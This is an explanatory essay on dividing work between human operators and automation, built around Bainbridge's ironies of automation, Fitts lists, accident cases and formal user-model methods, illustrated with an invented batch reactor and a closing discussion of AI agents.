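# Dividing tasks between operators and automation without losing the understanding that ad hoc decisions need

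## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Automation is the use of machines or programs to do work that people would otherwise do step by step. It seldom takes over a whole job. People and automatic controls share the work of running a chemical plant, an airliner or a ship's bridge, and somebody has to decide which tasks each should do. Researchers in human factors, or ergonomics, the study of how people work with machines, have examined this question since at least 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed giving each function to whichever does it better, people or machines.

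A division of tasks can fail as a whole even when each assignment looks sensible on its own. When automation takes over the frequent work and leaves operators the rare and difficult work, operators lose the work through which they learned how the system behaves.

### An invented control room

A hypothetical control room runs a batch reactor, a vessel that a crew fills, heats and cools on a planned temperature schedule, and empties before starting the next batch. In one year, an automatic cooling system makes 1,000 routine temperature corrections by opening and closing a valve. In the same year, 4 batches go wrong. Each time, the operator must decide whether to save the batch, rework it into something usable or dump it, while the automatic cooling keeps running. The temperature on the screen therefore depends on both the reaction and the cooling.

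If there are four cases a year and five crews share the shifts, at least one crew will see none that year.

The terms below each come with an example from this invented plant.

- An *operator* is the person responsible for a running system, part of whose work automation does: whoever sits at the reactor's control desk tonight.
- An *automated function* is a piece of work that a machine or program carries out without a person doing it step by step: the cooling valve opens when the temperature climbs above its target.
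- *Task allocation* (or function allocation) is the decision about which tasks, or parts of tasks, go to people and which to automated functions: the engineers give temperature corrections to the cooling system and leave the fate of a bad batch to the operator.
- A *routine task* occurs often, and someone can specify its correct handling in advance: bringing the reactor back to target after a drift of two degrees.
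- An *ad hoc decision* is one that a person makes for the case at hand because no procedure covers it: dumping a batch that has foamed in a way the manual does not describe.
- A *poorly structured task* is one whose goals, options or criteria are not fully given at the start, so that the person has to work them out on the way: saving a batch before anyone knows what quality the customer would still accept.
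- An *interactive task* is one that operator and automation carry out by responding to each other's steps: the operator adds solvent, the temperature drops, the cooling backs off, and the operator has to react to that.
- A *mental model* is what a person believes about how a system works and uses to predict what it will do: "if the valve shuts now, the temperature will rise for two minutes and then level off."

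One bad batch can involve several of these properties at once, but they are separate. A game of chess against a computer is interactive but well structured. Choosing a name for a new product is poorly structured and does not require a machine.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic statement of the problem is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She defined an irony as a set of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect.

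Bainbridge argues that a designer who considers people unreliable tries to remove them from the system, but can automate only what he or she knows how to automate. The operator gets the remaining tasks, which nobody chose because they suit a person or belong together. Bainbridge calls the result "an arbitrary collection of tasks" for which designers may have provided little support.

The operator now has to watch that the automatic system is working and, when it is not, call someone more experienced or take over. Taking over requires general knowledge of how the process behaves, which she says people build only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. It also requires a current sense of what the process is doing. She notes that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over the controls, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has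 been watching an automatic system lacks the practice and may lack the feel. By the time they take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so they need to take unusual actions and have more skill than average.

Monitoring is harder than it looks. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect abnormal conditions, and somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. In a batch process, the correct values also change over time, so the person watching must know how they should change throughout the process, which takes special training or special displays.

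Bainbridge identifies a logical problem with having people monitor automated decisions. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person can, taking more dimensions into account and using more exact criteria. The person then cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But the plant may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for those decisions, so it is unclear why that judgement would be good enough to review them.

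Written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so employers train operators to follow instructions and then expect them to fill in what is missing. Bainbridge sums this up as a paradox in which automation gives operators a task that only someone in active control could do.

She attaches conditions to this. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant can shut down automatically and nobody has to take over. Where alarms are frequent, operators get plenty of practice during ordinary work. The problem is worst in systems that are costly to stop and in which operators seldom have to step in. She suggests that these systems, which are the most successful, may need the greatest investment in training. The invented reactor is one of them, because dumping loses the batch and the operator steps in only 4 times a year.

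### The problem as five claims

For the purpose of dividing work between people and automation, the problem comes down to five claims, each leaning on the ones before it.

1. Designers automate frequent, well-specified tasks first.
2. Operators then no longer need detailed knowledge of the automation, and they lose it or never acquire it.
3. The tasks that remain are rare, interactive and poorly structured.
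4. Those tasks require knowing why the automation acts as it does and how far to rely on it.
5. Operators cannot work this out unaided.

In the invented control room, the engineers automate the 1,000 corrections because they know exactly how to make them. The operators stop thinking about how the cooling is controlled. When a batch starts producing too much heat, the screen still shows a normal temperature, because the automation keeps increasing the cooling to hold it there. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting against it until the trend is beyond control. The operator needs to know how much cooling it is taking to keep the temperature normal, and whether the system can keep that up. Someone making the corrections by hand would probably have noticed that each one took more water than the last.

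The list goes further than Bainbridge did by including knowledge of the automation itself, which an operator from the days of manual control may never have had. In her account, operators mostly lose knowledge of the process and skill in controlling it. She does come close to the fourth claim when she writes that an operator who disagrees with the computer can trace back through its decisions only if it uses methods and criteria, and works at a speed, that the operator can follow.

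The most disputable claims are that operators lose enough knowledge to matter and that they cannot make up for the loss without help. It is also uncertain in what order automation is introduced and how rare the leftover tasks are.

### What the accident record supports

*Automation, artificial intelligence and robotics*, an editorial for the fortieth anniversary of Bainbridge's paper, reported that the paper had 2,826 citations on Google Scholar. That count shows her influence but is weak evidence that she was right. The fullest later assessment is *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2018) by Barry Strauch, who had worked as an accident investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board. He compared her ironies with accidents at sea, in the air and in a pipeline control room, and judged that they remain unresolved. He expects them to stay unresolved because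 no developer can promise a system free of anomalies, so regulators and the public will keep demanding a human operator, who will be in the position Bainbridge described.

The accident on the cruise ship Crown Princess is his closest match to the five claims. The captain and the staff captain entered the wrong sea state into the ship's automatic navigation system, and the ship began to wander off its heading. To silence the alarms, they raised the steering limit, which allowed the rudder to swing further. About 17 minutes after first engaging the system, they handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. When the turns grew, the second mate switched the automation off and steered by hand, as operators learn to do in unfamiliar situations. His corrections set up a growing oscillation, the ship heeled to 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people on board were injured. He could not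 tell why the ship was turning because he did not know the settings. The captains knew the settings but did not understand their effect, so the case is more an example of knowledge that people never acquired than of knowledge they had lost.

The 2010 pipeline rupture near Marshall, Michigan, is more like the invented control room. Alarms went off almost at once in the control centre in Edmonton. For more than 17 hours the operators took them for a sign of column separation, a break in the flow inside the pipe. Twice they ran the pumps to close the supposed gap, which pushed more oil out through the rupture. They did call in supervisors, but the supervisors agreed with the wrong diagnosis. Bainbridge had warned of a similar problem, that a supervisor who has not kept up the relevant knowledge will be unable to take over either.

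Such cases show that the failure happens and what it looks like to the people involved, but not how often it happens. This is because Strauch chose accidents that illustrate the argument (he calls his paper a tribute), and accident files don't include the times when an operator took over and did well. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?*, reached a similar conclusion from case studies in three domains and conceded that published cases make it hard to tell how widespread the problem is.

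Strauch also grants that accidents have become less frequent. In 1983, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States, whereas when he wrote, the latest fatal jet transport accident there dated from 2013. This decline does not refute Bainbridge, because automation can prevent many accidents in routine work and still leave people worse prepared for the remaining cases. But the decline does mean that those cases are no argument against automating the routine work.

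His aviation cases cast some doubt on the idea that the tasks left to operators are rare. In New York in 1984, Amsterdam in 2009 and San Francisco in 2013, crews left airspeed control to an automatic throttle and failed to notice in time that it was not holding the speed they had selected. Approaching a runway is routine for an airline pilot, but it is rare for the automation to fail to hold the selected speed during the approach. The claim about rare tasks is therefore safer if it covers rare cases within frequent tasks, which a list of whole tasks will miss.

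### Whether operators really lose the knowledge

The bluntest dissent comes from de Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*. They cite Bainbridge among researchers who have said for decades that people supervise automation poorly and inevitably lose vigilance and awareness of the situation. They write that the field's "doomsday predictions" seem to hold little validity, and they draw their evidence from driving. In one study they cite, drivers using Tesla's Autopilot reported more attentiveness and less fatigue. In another, drivers stayed "functionally vigilant" and responded effectively to challenging situations. They add that sales of cars with such systems keep rising, with no sign of a significant increase in fatal accidents.

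That is a fair objection to the word "inevitably", but it applies only partly to the five claims. A driver watches a road that changes every second, and the right response is usually to brake or steer, whereas the operator of the invented reactor watches a steady screen and must decide what a batch is still worth. An operator can also stay attentive without knowing why the automation acts. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, responded by defending the field as a vital profession, but the dispute over the field's worth does not settle what happens to a particular operator's knowledge.

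*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) accepts that skills decay with disuse, but points out that accounts like Bainbridge's leave open how much checking ability an organisation needs when an automated check fails, how long that ability lasts, and how long it takes to rebuild. Without some estimate of these, anyone dividing up work can't tell whether losing the skill would be a nuisance or a disaster.

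*GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) describes generative AI as automating every stage of a task at once, from gathering information to specifying the action, for untrained people and in any domain. If so, designers no longer start with frequent, well-specified work, and the first claim fits industrial control better than chat assistants. The same paper notes that researchers established the classical effects of automation only in trained operators working in bounded domains, so the effects may not carry over unchanged. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises the possibility that untrained users never form the basic skills, in which case the question for them may be less about loss.

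### Hollnagel and Dekker's objection

*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea of irony to the discipline that adopted it. Hollnagel and Dekker object that human factors treats people as rather poor machine parts, and the variability of their performance as a defect to be suppressed through training, procedures, design and automation. They hold that this variability keeps systems running. Work as people do it always differs from work as designers imagine it, and people make up the difference by adjusting to circumstances, so suppressing their adjustments would remove what the design depends on.

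To make the point about automation, they formally describe a machine as a set of inputs, outputs and internal states, with rules for moving between them. Such a machine responds properly only to inputs it can recognise. Given any other input, it may do nothing, drop into a default state, or end up in a state that nobody anticipated. A person working with it must therefore act like a second machine, giving one of a few expected responses. The cooling system of the invented reactor might accept a new target temperature or a switch to manual, but the operator has no way to tell it to wait because the batch may be worth saving.

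They also criticize what they call the substitution principle, the assumption that a machine can replace a person in one part of the work without changing the rest. This holds only where the parts do not interact. They say that Bainbridge did not address this principle explicitly, but her paper is closer to theirs on this point than they suggest. Although she did not name the principle, she wrote that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder, and that assigning people and machines the tasks each does best is no longer enough.

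The objection is stronger against the claim that operators cannot work things out unaided, because that claim comes close to treating the operator as a fallible machine part. Hollnagel and Dekker cite a study of anaesthetic teams who received a new patient-monitoring system that suited their work badly. The teams themselves devised an elaborate routine of plugging, labelling and reconfiguring before each operation so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure, and they came to call the result the "normal" screen.

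Their other main example, the two fatal accidents of the Boeing 737 MAX, shows the opposite. Software that the manufacturer had not disclosed to pilots or airlines pushed the nose down, and the pilots, as Hollnagel and Dekker write, did not stand much of a chance. Variability could not help them because they had no means of finding out what the automation was doing. The anaesthetic teams, by contrast, met the same awkward equipment at every operation and could rearrange it before the patient depended on it. Bainbridge similarly concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but are less effective under it. The operator of the invented reactor gets 4 cases a year, probably all different, and each occurs while the cooling is running. With a simulator and enough time, the same operator might well work out what the cooling was doing.

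## Sorting the tasks and tracing the knowledge they share

Engineers have several rules for deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines, and most cover one task at a time. That makes them easy to apply, but it hides a dependence between tasks that worried Bainbridge. Operators learn what the difficult work requires by doing the easy work.

### The rules engineers have followed

The best-known rule comes from a list of 11 abilities in a 1951 report on air traffic control, which Fitts edited. Fitts and his co-authors judged people better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns in it, improvising, remembering a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions, and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding quickly with smooth and precise force, repeating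 routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning by deduction, and doing many things at once. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, spell out the literal reading of the list, which is to automate what machines do better and give operators the rest.

In *leftover allocation*, the practice that Bainbridge criticised, engineers skip the comparison, automate as much as they can and leave the rest to people. *The Theoretical Rationale of the STSD Tool* (Grote, Waefler and colleagues, 2002) lists it alongside a cost rule, which assigns each task to people or automation, whichever is cheaper, and leaves out know-how because it is hard to price.

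In the invented control room, all of these rules divide the tasks the same way. Correcting the temperature is repetitive, easy to program and cheaper for a machine to do, so the cooling system makes the 1,000 corrections and the operator handles the 4 bad batches.

Grote and colleagues argue for *complementary allocation*, which means dividing the work so that people and machines together achieve something neither could alone, and so that people keep the knowledge and control this requires. Their method, KOMPASS, has criteria at three levels. Operators must be able to understand, predict and influence the automated process. Each person's job must form a meaningful whole, with decisions to make and opportunities to learn. The people in the work system must have the skills and authority to deal with a disturbance where it starts, before it spreads. At the reactor, this might mean that the operator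 plans the cooling for each batch and the automation carries out the plan, or that operators make the corrections themselves in some batches. A design team still has to work out which division of tasks would meet the criteria.

### The dispute over the Fitts list

Critics have attacked the list for over 60 years. Jordan, whose 1963 paper de Winter and Dodou quote at length, accepted that the facts in all the versions of the list were correct but rejected the comparison between people and machines. He argued that a machine can replace a person to the extent that the two are comparable. The psychologist James Reason later put this as a paradox in which a machine should do any task that someone can describe exactly, leaving the rest to human flexibility. By that argument, the Fitts rule turns into leftover allocation as engineers learn to describe more tasks. Fitts himself had seen the difficulty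 by 1962, when he called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) object to the substitution principle, as Hollnagel and Dekker do. (MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", is a later nickname for the list.) They argue that counting who does what cannot work because people have to adapt their skills and routines to the automation. For example, Boy (2020), in *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years*, recalls that engineers in the 1980s thought they were adding automation to airline cockpits in small steps, while the pilot's job changed from controlling the aircraft's path to managing the systems that controlled it. A list of abilities would not have predicted this change.

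Dekker and Woods prefer to ask how to make people and automation get along. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argue that this requires observability and directability. Users must be able to see what the automation is doing and what it will do next, and to redirect it smoothly when they see a need to. The operator of the invented reactor would need a display of the cooling system's next actions and a command that makes it hold off.

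De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory that explains the divisions engineers have already made. They say it was never meant to guide engineering decisions. It does quite well as a theory because it is simple, covers many kinds of work, and matches what happened in aviation and industry, where machines took over routine control and people kept diagnosis and planning. They add that theories of complementarity do not specify whether to automate a particular function, and are hard to disprove.

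The defence succeeds in showing that the list predicts what engineers will automate. But this gives no reason to think that the resulting division is good, and Bainbridge's complaint is about the divisions that the list predicts. De Winter and Dodou also note the 1951 report's warning that pilots who rely too much on an autopilot may lose some of their skill in manual control. Fitts deserves credit for the warning, but it is not in the list, so someone using only the list would miss it. De Winter and Dodou's point against the critics still stands, because somebody has to decide who or what works the cooling valve, and "make them get along" does not settle that.

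### Sorting by frequency and by specification

The first step in a workable procedure is to determine how often a case occurs and how completely someone can specify its correct handling in advance. People tend to treat these two questions as one because the answers often coincide.

The entries to sort should be individual cases, since a frequent task can include rare ones. They should also come from watching people work, since a list copied from the manual will contain only what is prescribed. Boy calls this the task and distinguishes it from the activity, which is what people actually do.

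How often each person does a task matters because people learn and forget individually. If the five invented crews share the work equally, each would make 200 corrections a year if they were done by hand, but would see only 0.8 bad batches a year, or one every 15 months. If bad batches fall on crews at random, the chance that a given crew sees none in a year is (4/5)⁴, or about 41 percent, so on average about two of the five crews would go a year without one.

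For the second scale, the most careful account of what it means to specify a problem is Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*. Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, counted a problem as well structured to the extent that it meets six conditions:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting state, the goal and every other state that it may reach or consider.
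3. The solver can represent all the permitted moves, as well as moves that it might consider without knowing whether they are permitted.
4. The solver can represent any knowledge that it may acquire about the problem.
5. If the problem involves acting on the world, the representation reflects with complete accuracy how the world will respond.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

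Correcting a two-degree drift comes close to meeting all six conditions. Handling a bad batch fails the first condition if nobody knows what quality the customer would accept. It fails the fourth if the operator thinks of a new option halfway through, such as blending the batch into a good one, and the fifth if nobody can predict how a foaming mixture will react to more solvent.

Simon argued that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Even chess, the standard example of a well-structured task, qualifies only while a player is considering a single move. Over a whole game, the opponent's replies keep changing the problem. He also held that the world mostly presents ill-structured problems, which become well structured when someone prepares them for a solver, and he saw merit in the view that much of the effort goes into this preparation. The tasks to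 be sorted are therefore well specified to different degrees, and a task can look well specified because someone has already done the difficult work of preparing it.

Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, gives some reference points for this scale, starting from three kinds of behaviour that the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen distinguished. *Skill-based* behaviour is a practised, nearly automatic response to the gap between the actual and the intended state, such as a pilot keeping an aircraft level. *Rule-based* behaviour means recognising a situation and following the procedure for it, such as a pilot consulting the manual when an engine warning light comes on. *Knowledge-based* behaviour means using a mental model to form a plan when no procedure determines what to do. Her example is the captain who lost both engines over New York in 2009 and decided to land on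 the Hudson River.

Cummings adds *expertise*, which people gain only by using their knowledge under very different and uncertain conditions. A pilot with thousands of trouble-free hours is, on her account, less of an expert than one who has dealt with many failures in the same time. She then recommends a role for automation in each case:

- Skill-based work is the best candidate for automation, provided that the sensors are reliable.
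- Rule-based work is a possible candidate, provided that the rules are well established and tested.
- In knowledge-based work, automation can help to organise, filter and combine data.
- Where the work takes expertise, people reason better, and automation can assist as a teammate.

Uncertainty increases from the first of these to the last, and it can change the recommendation. For instance, planning a route follows rules, but a route planner without information about an accident ahead may choose a blocked road.

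Her scheme is more useful than the Fitts list because it attaches conditions to each recommendation. But it still rates the reactor's temperature corrections as the best task to automate, without considering what operators learn by making them.

### Rare tasks with a procedure, frequent tasks without one

Almost any rule would give frequent, well-specified work to automation, and most rules would leave rare, poorly structured work to people. Work that is frequent but poorly structured, or rare but well specified, takes more thought to assign.

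Suppose the invented reactor loses its cooling water about once in ten years. The response is fully specified, with operators stopping the feed and then injecting a chemical that ends the reaction. The case for automating this rare work is strong, because time is short and no crew will get real practice. Operators would also lose little, since one event in ten years teaches them hardly anything. The emergency that led to the Hudson landing had both specified and unspecified parts. In Cummings's account, the aircraft's automation handled the specified part by trimming the plane and computing the best gliding speed, which left the captain free to decide where to come down.

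The hard part is recognising that the rare case has occurred. Cummings notes that a single warning sound can signal several different failures, and that iced-up sensors gave the pilots false information in the 2009 Air France crash. An automatic shutdown that depends on one flow sensor could dump a good batch or fail to act on a dangerous one. The decision whether to automate therefore depends on how good the sensors are and how much harm a false alarm would do, and little on how often the case occurs.

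Some of these functions need neither an operator nor a controller. In their review *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission point out that in large water-cooled nuclear reactors the reaction slows down by itself as the temperature rises. They want designers to take such physical properties into account when allocating safety functions. The designer of a batch reactor might similarly dilute the mixture until it cannot overheat. Engineered passive features, such as cooling by natural circulation, are less reliable, because a valve left closed after maintenance can disable them.

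Frequent but poorly structured work is easier to overlook. Suppose the invented plant receives 100 deliveries of raw material a year, each slightly different. Before each one goes into production, the operator decides whether to use it as it is, heat it more slowly or send it back. No rule covers this decision, because the laboratory measures only some of the properties that matter. Under leftover allocation, the operator gets this work for lack of an alternative, and nobody counts it as an asset. Yet it is probably the best training in the plant, because the operator has to use judgement twice a week and can see the result within a day.

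Work of this kind tends to become more structured with repetition. Simon recalls that he and Allen Newell had argued that if the effort lay only in giving problems a structure, only the first in a series of similar tasks would be a problem at all. Some of the structure does carry over. After a few hundred deliveries, an experienced operator has informal rules, and an engineer can write some of them down and automate them, which is worth doing for the clear cases. For the rest, the operator and the automation may do better together than either would alone. Cummings reports a study of search tasks in which one operator oversaw several robots. Results were up to 50 percent better when the operator could coach the automation than when it worked by itself. That figure is the top of the range from one laboratory setting, so it shows that guidance can help a great deal, but not how much it usually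 helps.

### Recording what each task uses and what it teaches

After sorting the cases, the designer should add two entries to each, one for the knowledge a person needs to handle it and one for the knowledge a person gains by handling it. The entries for the invented control room might look like this.

| Case | Times a year | Knowledge it uses | Knowledge that doing it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
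| Correcting the temperature | 1,000 | Target temperature; what the valve does | How fast the reactor responds; how much cooling a normal batch takes at each stage |
| Judging a delivery of raw material | 100 | How similar deliveries behaved | How variations in the material change the heat a batch gives off |
| Shutting down after loss of cooling water | 0.1 | The written procedure | Almost nothing, because it is too rare |
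| Saving, reworking or dumping a bad batch | 4 | How fast the reactor responds; how much cooling is normal; how the material affects heat; what the customer will accept | What failing batches look like; which rescues work |

The task in the last row requires knowledge that operators gain from doing the tasks in the first two. An operator can tell that a batch is taking too much cooling only by knowing how much is normal, and people who make the corrections by hand learn that without trying. When the cooling system takes over the corrections, the bad-batch row stays the same, but operators lose one source of the knowledge it requires. A rule that considers each row separately doesn't account for this loss.

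No row produces knowledge of the automation itself, which the operator also needs whenever the cooling system is running.

The idea behind the two extra columns has some support. In *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, a review of research on when to automate cognitive work, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note that people may need the awareness they build in one task for later tasks. They advise against full automation where workers must remain able to do the task manually.

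Grote and colleagues recount an older case from British coal mines, where productivity fell after new machinery was introduced. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute in London found that managers had replaced small teams, whose members could do each other's work, with large shift groups of specialists. When a disturbance affected several tasks at once, the specialists had neither the competence nor the motivation to resolve it among themselves. The case concerns dividing work among people rather than between people and automation. The pay system also changed at the same time, so lost knowledge explains only part of the decline. Still, the case shows that a division of work can make sense for each task separately and fail when a problem affects several tasks.

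The table's entries are guesses until somebody checks them, for example by asking operators who have rescued a bad batch what they noticed first and where they learned to notice it. The table also doesn't show how much of each task operators need to do to learn from it. Making all 1,000 corrections by hand would surely teach more than anyone needs, and the first 50 may teach most of it.

Where operators lose a source of knowledge, the designer can return part of the task to them, provide the knowledge through training or displays, or change the plant so that the difficult decision no longer needs it. The table helps with the first option by showing which task is worth returning. Dickerson and colleagues describe systems that hand work back whenever an operator has too little to do, to preserve manual skills. Workload alone is a poor basis for choosing that work, since almost any task will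 occupy an idle operator. Performance can be a worse basis, because it can give the least practice to the people who need it most. In an assembly system from their review, the robot took on more of the work whenever the person slowed down or made too many errors.

### What AI agents change

The first of the five claims was that designers automate frequent, well-specified tasks first. For decades it was roughly true that they could automate little else, because a programmer had to write the rules or supply labelled examples. An AI agent, a program usually built around a language model, takes a goal in ordinary language and chooses its own steps towards it, so nobody has to specify beforehand how to handle a case. This fits the account of generative AI in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026).

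Older statements about what machines cannot do are therefore poor guides to allocation. When Cummings placed knowledge-based reasoning beyond computers "for now", her evidence included a program that recognised cats in unlabelled images with 15.8 percent accuracy. Dickerson and colleagues write that newer systems in some cases rival or exceed people at work once thought uniquely human, and that the Fitts list may have no further role. They offer this as a reason for their review of 123 sources, so it is an informed judgement and not a finding. The 1951 report allowed for such advances. It compared people only with "present-day machines" and disclaimed any ability to foresee later ones.

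Simon argued in 1973 that artificial intelligence could deal with ill-structured problems using known kinds of processes. He also held that how well structured a problem is depends partly on the solver's power, so a better solver can make a task automatable even if the task hasn't changed.

The old claim no longer holds as a limit on what machines can take on, but part of it survives in a different form. With conventional automation, anyone who could program a task could usually check the result too, because both depended on the same specification. But an agent can propose what to do with a foaming batch even when nobody has a definite test of whether the proposal is right. Simon's first condition therefore remains unmet, and someone still has to judge the proposal.

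Frequency also matters because a plant can measure an agent's performance only on cases that occur. Suppose an agent gives the right advice on all 4 bad batches in its first year. If the cases are independent and equally difficult, its error rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After 100 correct judgements on raw material, the same calculation gives about 3 percent. The plant may also be unable to tell whether advice on a bad batch was right, because a crew that dumps the batch never finds out whether it could have saved it.

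The tasks left to people depend partly on which ones the plant decides to keep for them. *Using Task Descriptions with Explicit Representation of Allocation of Functions* (Bouzekri, Canny and colleagues, 2019) separates who performs a function from who has the authority to decide on it and who is responsible for the outcome. A plant could have an agent work out the options for a bad batch and leave the decision and the responsibility to the operator. The operator would also contribute information that no database holds, such as an odd smell or the way a repaired pump now sounds. Irons and colleagues cite the argument that sustained back-and-forth between a person and an AI system suits novel situations best, because neither has a solution ready.

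This arrangement makes the two knowledge columns more important. People learn by working out what the problem is, and they lose that chance when an agent does it for them. In the invented plant, the 100 deliveries are the obvious next task to hand over, because they are frequent enough for automation to save money and for the agent to be tested properly. They are also the only frequent work through which operators still learn how a batch gives off heat. If the agent takes them over, operators will keep the authority to dump a batch but have no regular work that teaches them when to do so.

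## Working out what the operator must know about the automation

Operators in the invented control room learn nothing from their work about how the cooling system itself behaves, so somebody has to decide what to tell them. They cannot learn everything about it, and the controller's program may run to thousands of lines, most of which make no difference to what they do. But which details matter depends on the task, so whoever decides what to leave out must first know which tasks the operators keep.

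*Formal Analysis and Automatic Generation of User Interfaces* (Heymann and Degani, 2007) gives a procedure for deciding what the operator must know about the automation. The procedure takes a complete description of the machine and a list of the user's tasks, and produces the simplest model of the machine that would let a person carry out those tasks. The reasoning is useful even when done roughly, on paper.

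### Heymann and Degani's method

The method has four steps.

1. *Describe the machine as states and transitions.* A state is a condition in which the machine responds to events in a fixed way. A transition is a change from one state to another. The user can cause it by pressing a button, or it can happen without the user, for example when a sensor fails.
2. *Group the states by what the task requires the user to tell apart.* If the user should act differently in two states, they belong in different groups.
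3. *Merge states that the user never needs to distinguish.* Two states in the same group can merge only if they also stay together afterwards, so that any event leads from both of them to the same group, and so does any series of events. To find out, the analyst lists all pairs of states and crosses out those whose members are in different groups. The analyst then crosses out any pair from which a single event leads to a pair already crossed out, and repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining pairs can merge.
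4. *Check that the user can always tell the present group and predict the next.* The analyst runs the machine and the simplified picture side by side, gives both the same events, and looks for any point at which they disagree.

Heymann and Degani call the simplified picture the user model. It describes what a mental model would have to contain, whether or not any real person has it in mind. They call the user model and its display *correct* if a person relying on them can always identify the machine's current group and predict which group it will enter next. They call them *succinct* if nothing simpler would still be correct. Sometimes several solutions are equally small, and the designer has to choose one.

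The check also works on a display and manual that already exist. It can find three kinds of fault:

- In an *error state*, the user believes that the machine is in one group when it is in another.
- In a *restricting state*, the machine can make a change that the user model does not include, so the user may set it off unknowingly.
- In an *augmenting state*, the user model includes a change that the machine cannot make at that point.

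### A cooling controller with four states

Suppose the controller in the invented control room has these four states.

| State | What the controller is doing | What takes it to another state |
|---|---|---|
| Within range | Adjusting the valve, with room to open it further | The batch needs the full flow of water (to "at its limit"); the main sensor fails (to "on the back-up sensor"); the operator presses MANUAL |
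| At its limit | Holding the valve fully open | The batch needs less water (to "within range"); the main sensor fails (to "on the back-up sensor"); the operator presses MANUAL |
| On the back-up sensor | Adjusting the valve according to a slower thermometer | Someone repairs the main sensor (to "within range"); the operator presses MANUAL |
| Manual | Leaving the valve to the operator | The operator presses AUTO (to "within range") |

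After a repair, or when the operator presses AUTO, the controller starts within range and immediately moves on if the batch or the sensor requires it.

During a routine batch, the operator needs to know only whether the valve is under automatic or manual control, so the four states fall into two groups, automatic (the first three) and manual. Of the six possible pairs of states, the three that include the manual state are crossed out at once because their members are in different groups. The other three remain because a hotter batch, a cooler batch, a failed sensor or a repair never takes the controller out of the automatic group, and pressing MANUAL always does. The three automatic states can therefore merge, and a single lamp showing AUTO or MANUAL is enough. The operator can safely do this task without knowing about the back-up sensor.

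Suppose the operator wants to save a weak batch by adding reactant by hand. Each portion gives off heat. If the controller is within range, it opens the valve further to remove the heat. If it is at its limit, it can't increase the cooling, so the temperature rises, which speeds up the reaction and produces more heat. Adding reactant is therefore safe in the first state but dangerous in the second, even though the screen may have shown the same temperature beforehand. It is also dangerous when the back-up sensor is in use, because that slower thermometer may register the rise too late.

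The groups are now "may add" (within range), "must not add" (at its limit or on the back-up sensor) and "manual", where the operator controls the water. The two "must not add" states can't merge either, because an operator who knows only "must not add" can't predict whether waiting will help. Once the batch settles, a controller at its limit will return to "within range" and adding becomes safe, but one on the back-up sensor will stay there until somebody repairs the main sensor. Keeping one more task has raised the number of states the operator must distinguish from two to four.

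The AUTO lamp that was correct for the routine batch now produces an error state, because the operator may think the controller is in "may add" when it is in "must not add". The controller would have a restricting state if pressing the TEST button also switched it to the back-up sensor and the manual omitted this. It would have an augmenting state if the screen showed AUTO as available when the controller would not switch to it. In a real case, the undisclosed software on the Boeing 737 MAX resembles an extreme restricting fault.

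Operators need to see which of the four states the controller is in, as well as know what each state means. If the screen shows only the temperature, an operator trained to understand "at its limit" still can't tell when the controller is in that state. The invented plant would need to add a display of the valve's position and a lamp for the back-up sensor.

Each task that a designer leaves to operators can never simplify the user model they need, and may complicate it by requiring distinctions that their other tasks did not. The designer can sometimes avoid some of this added knowledge by changing the plant. For instance, a lock could keep the reactant hatch closed unless the controller was within range. Operators would then no longer need to know the four states to avoid the dangerous addition, but they would still need to know them to plan a rescue, because they would have to predict when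 the hatch would open again.

### Full control as a later variant

In *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur describe a related idea, the *full-control property*, as a formal relation between a system and the mental model that somebody uses to operate it. The property distinguishes commands, which the user gives, from observations, which are changes that the machine makes and the user can see. A mental model gives full control if, after any series of events, the user knows exactly which commands the machine will accept and expects every observation that might come next. The property still holds if the user also expects observations that never occur.

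In its basic form, full control covers every command that the machine accepts, whereas Heymann and Degani start from the user's tasks. Full control therefore better suits an operator who might have to do anything with the machine, but it may require knowledge that someone with a narrower job doesn't need.

For some machines, no mental model gives the operator full control. Suppose the invented controller sometimes accepted AUTO and sometimes refused it, and the operator could see no difference between the two cases. No training could teach the operator which to expect, so the engineers would have to change the controller or the display. In his thesis, Combéfis characterises the machines for which a suitable model exists and gives three algorithms for generating one. He tried the approach on a large autopilot example and found both known and new automation surprises, which are cases where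 automation does something its user did not expect.

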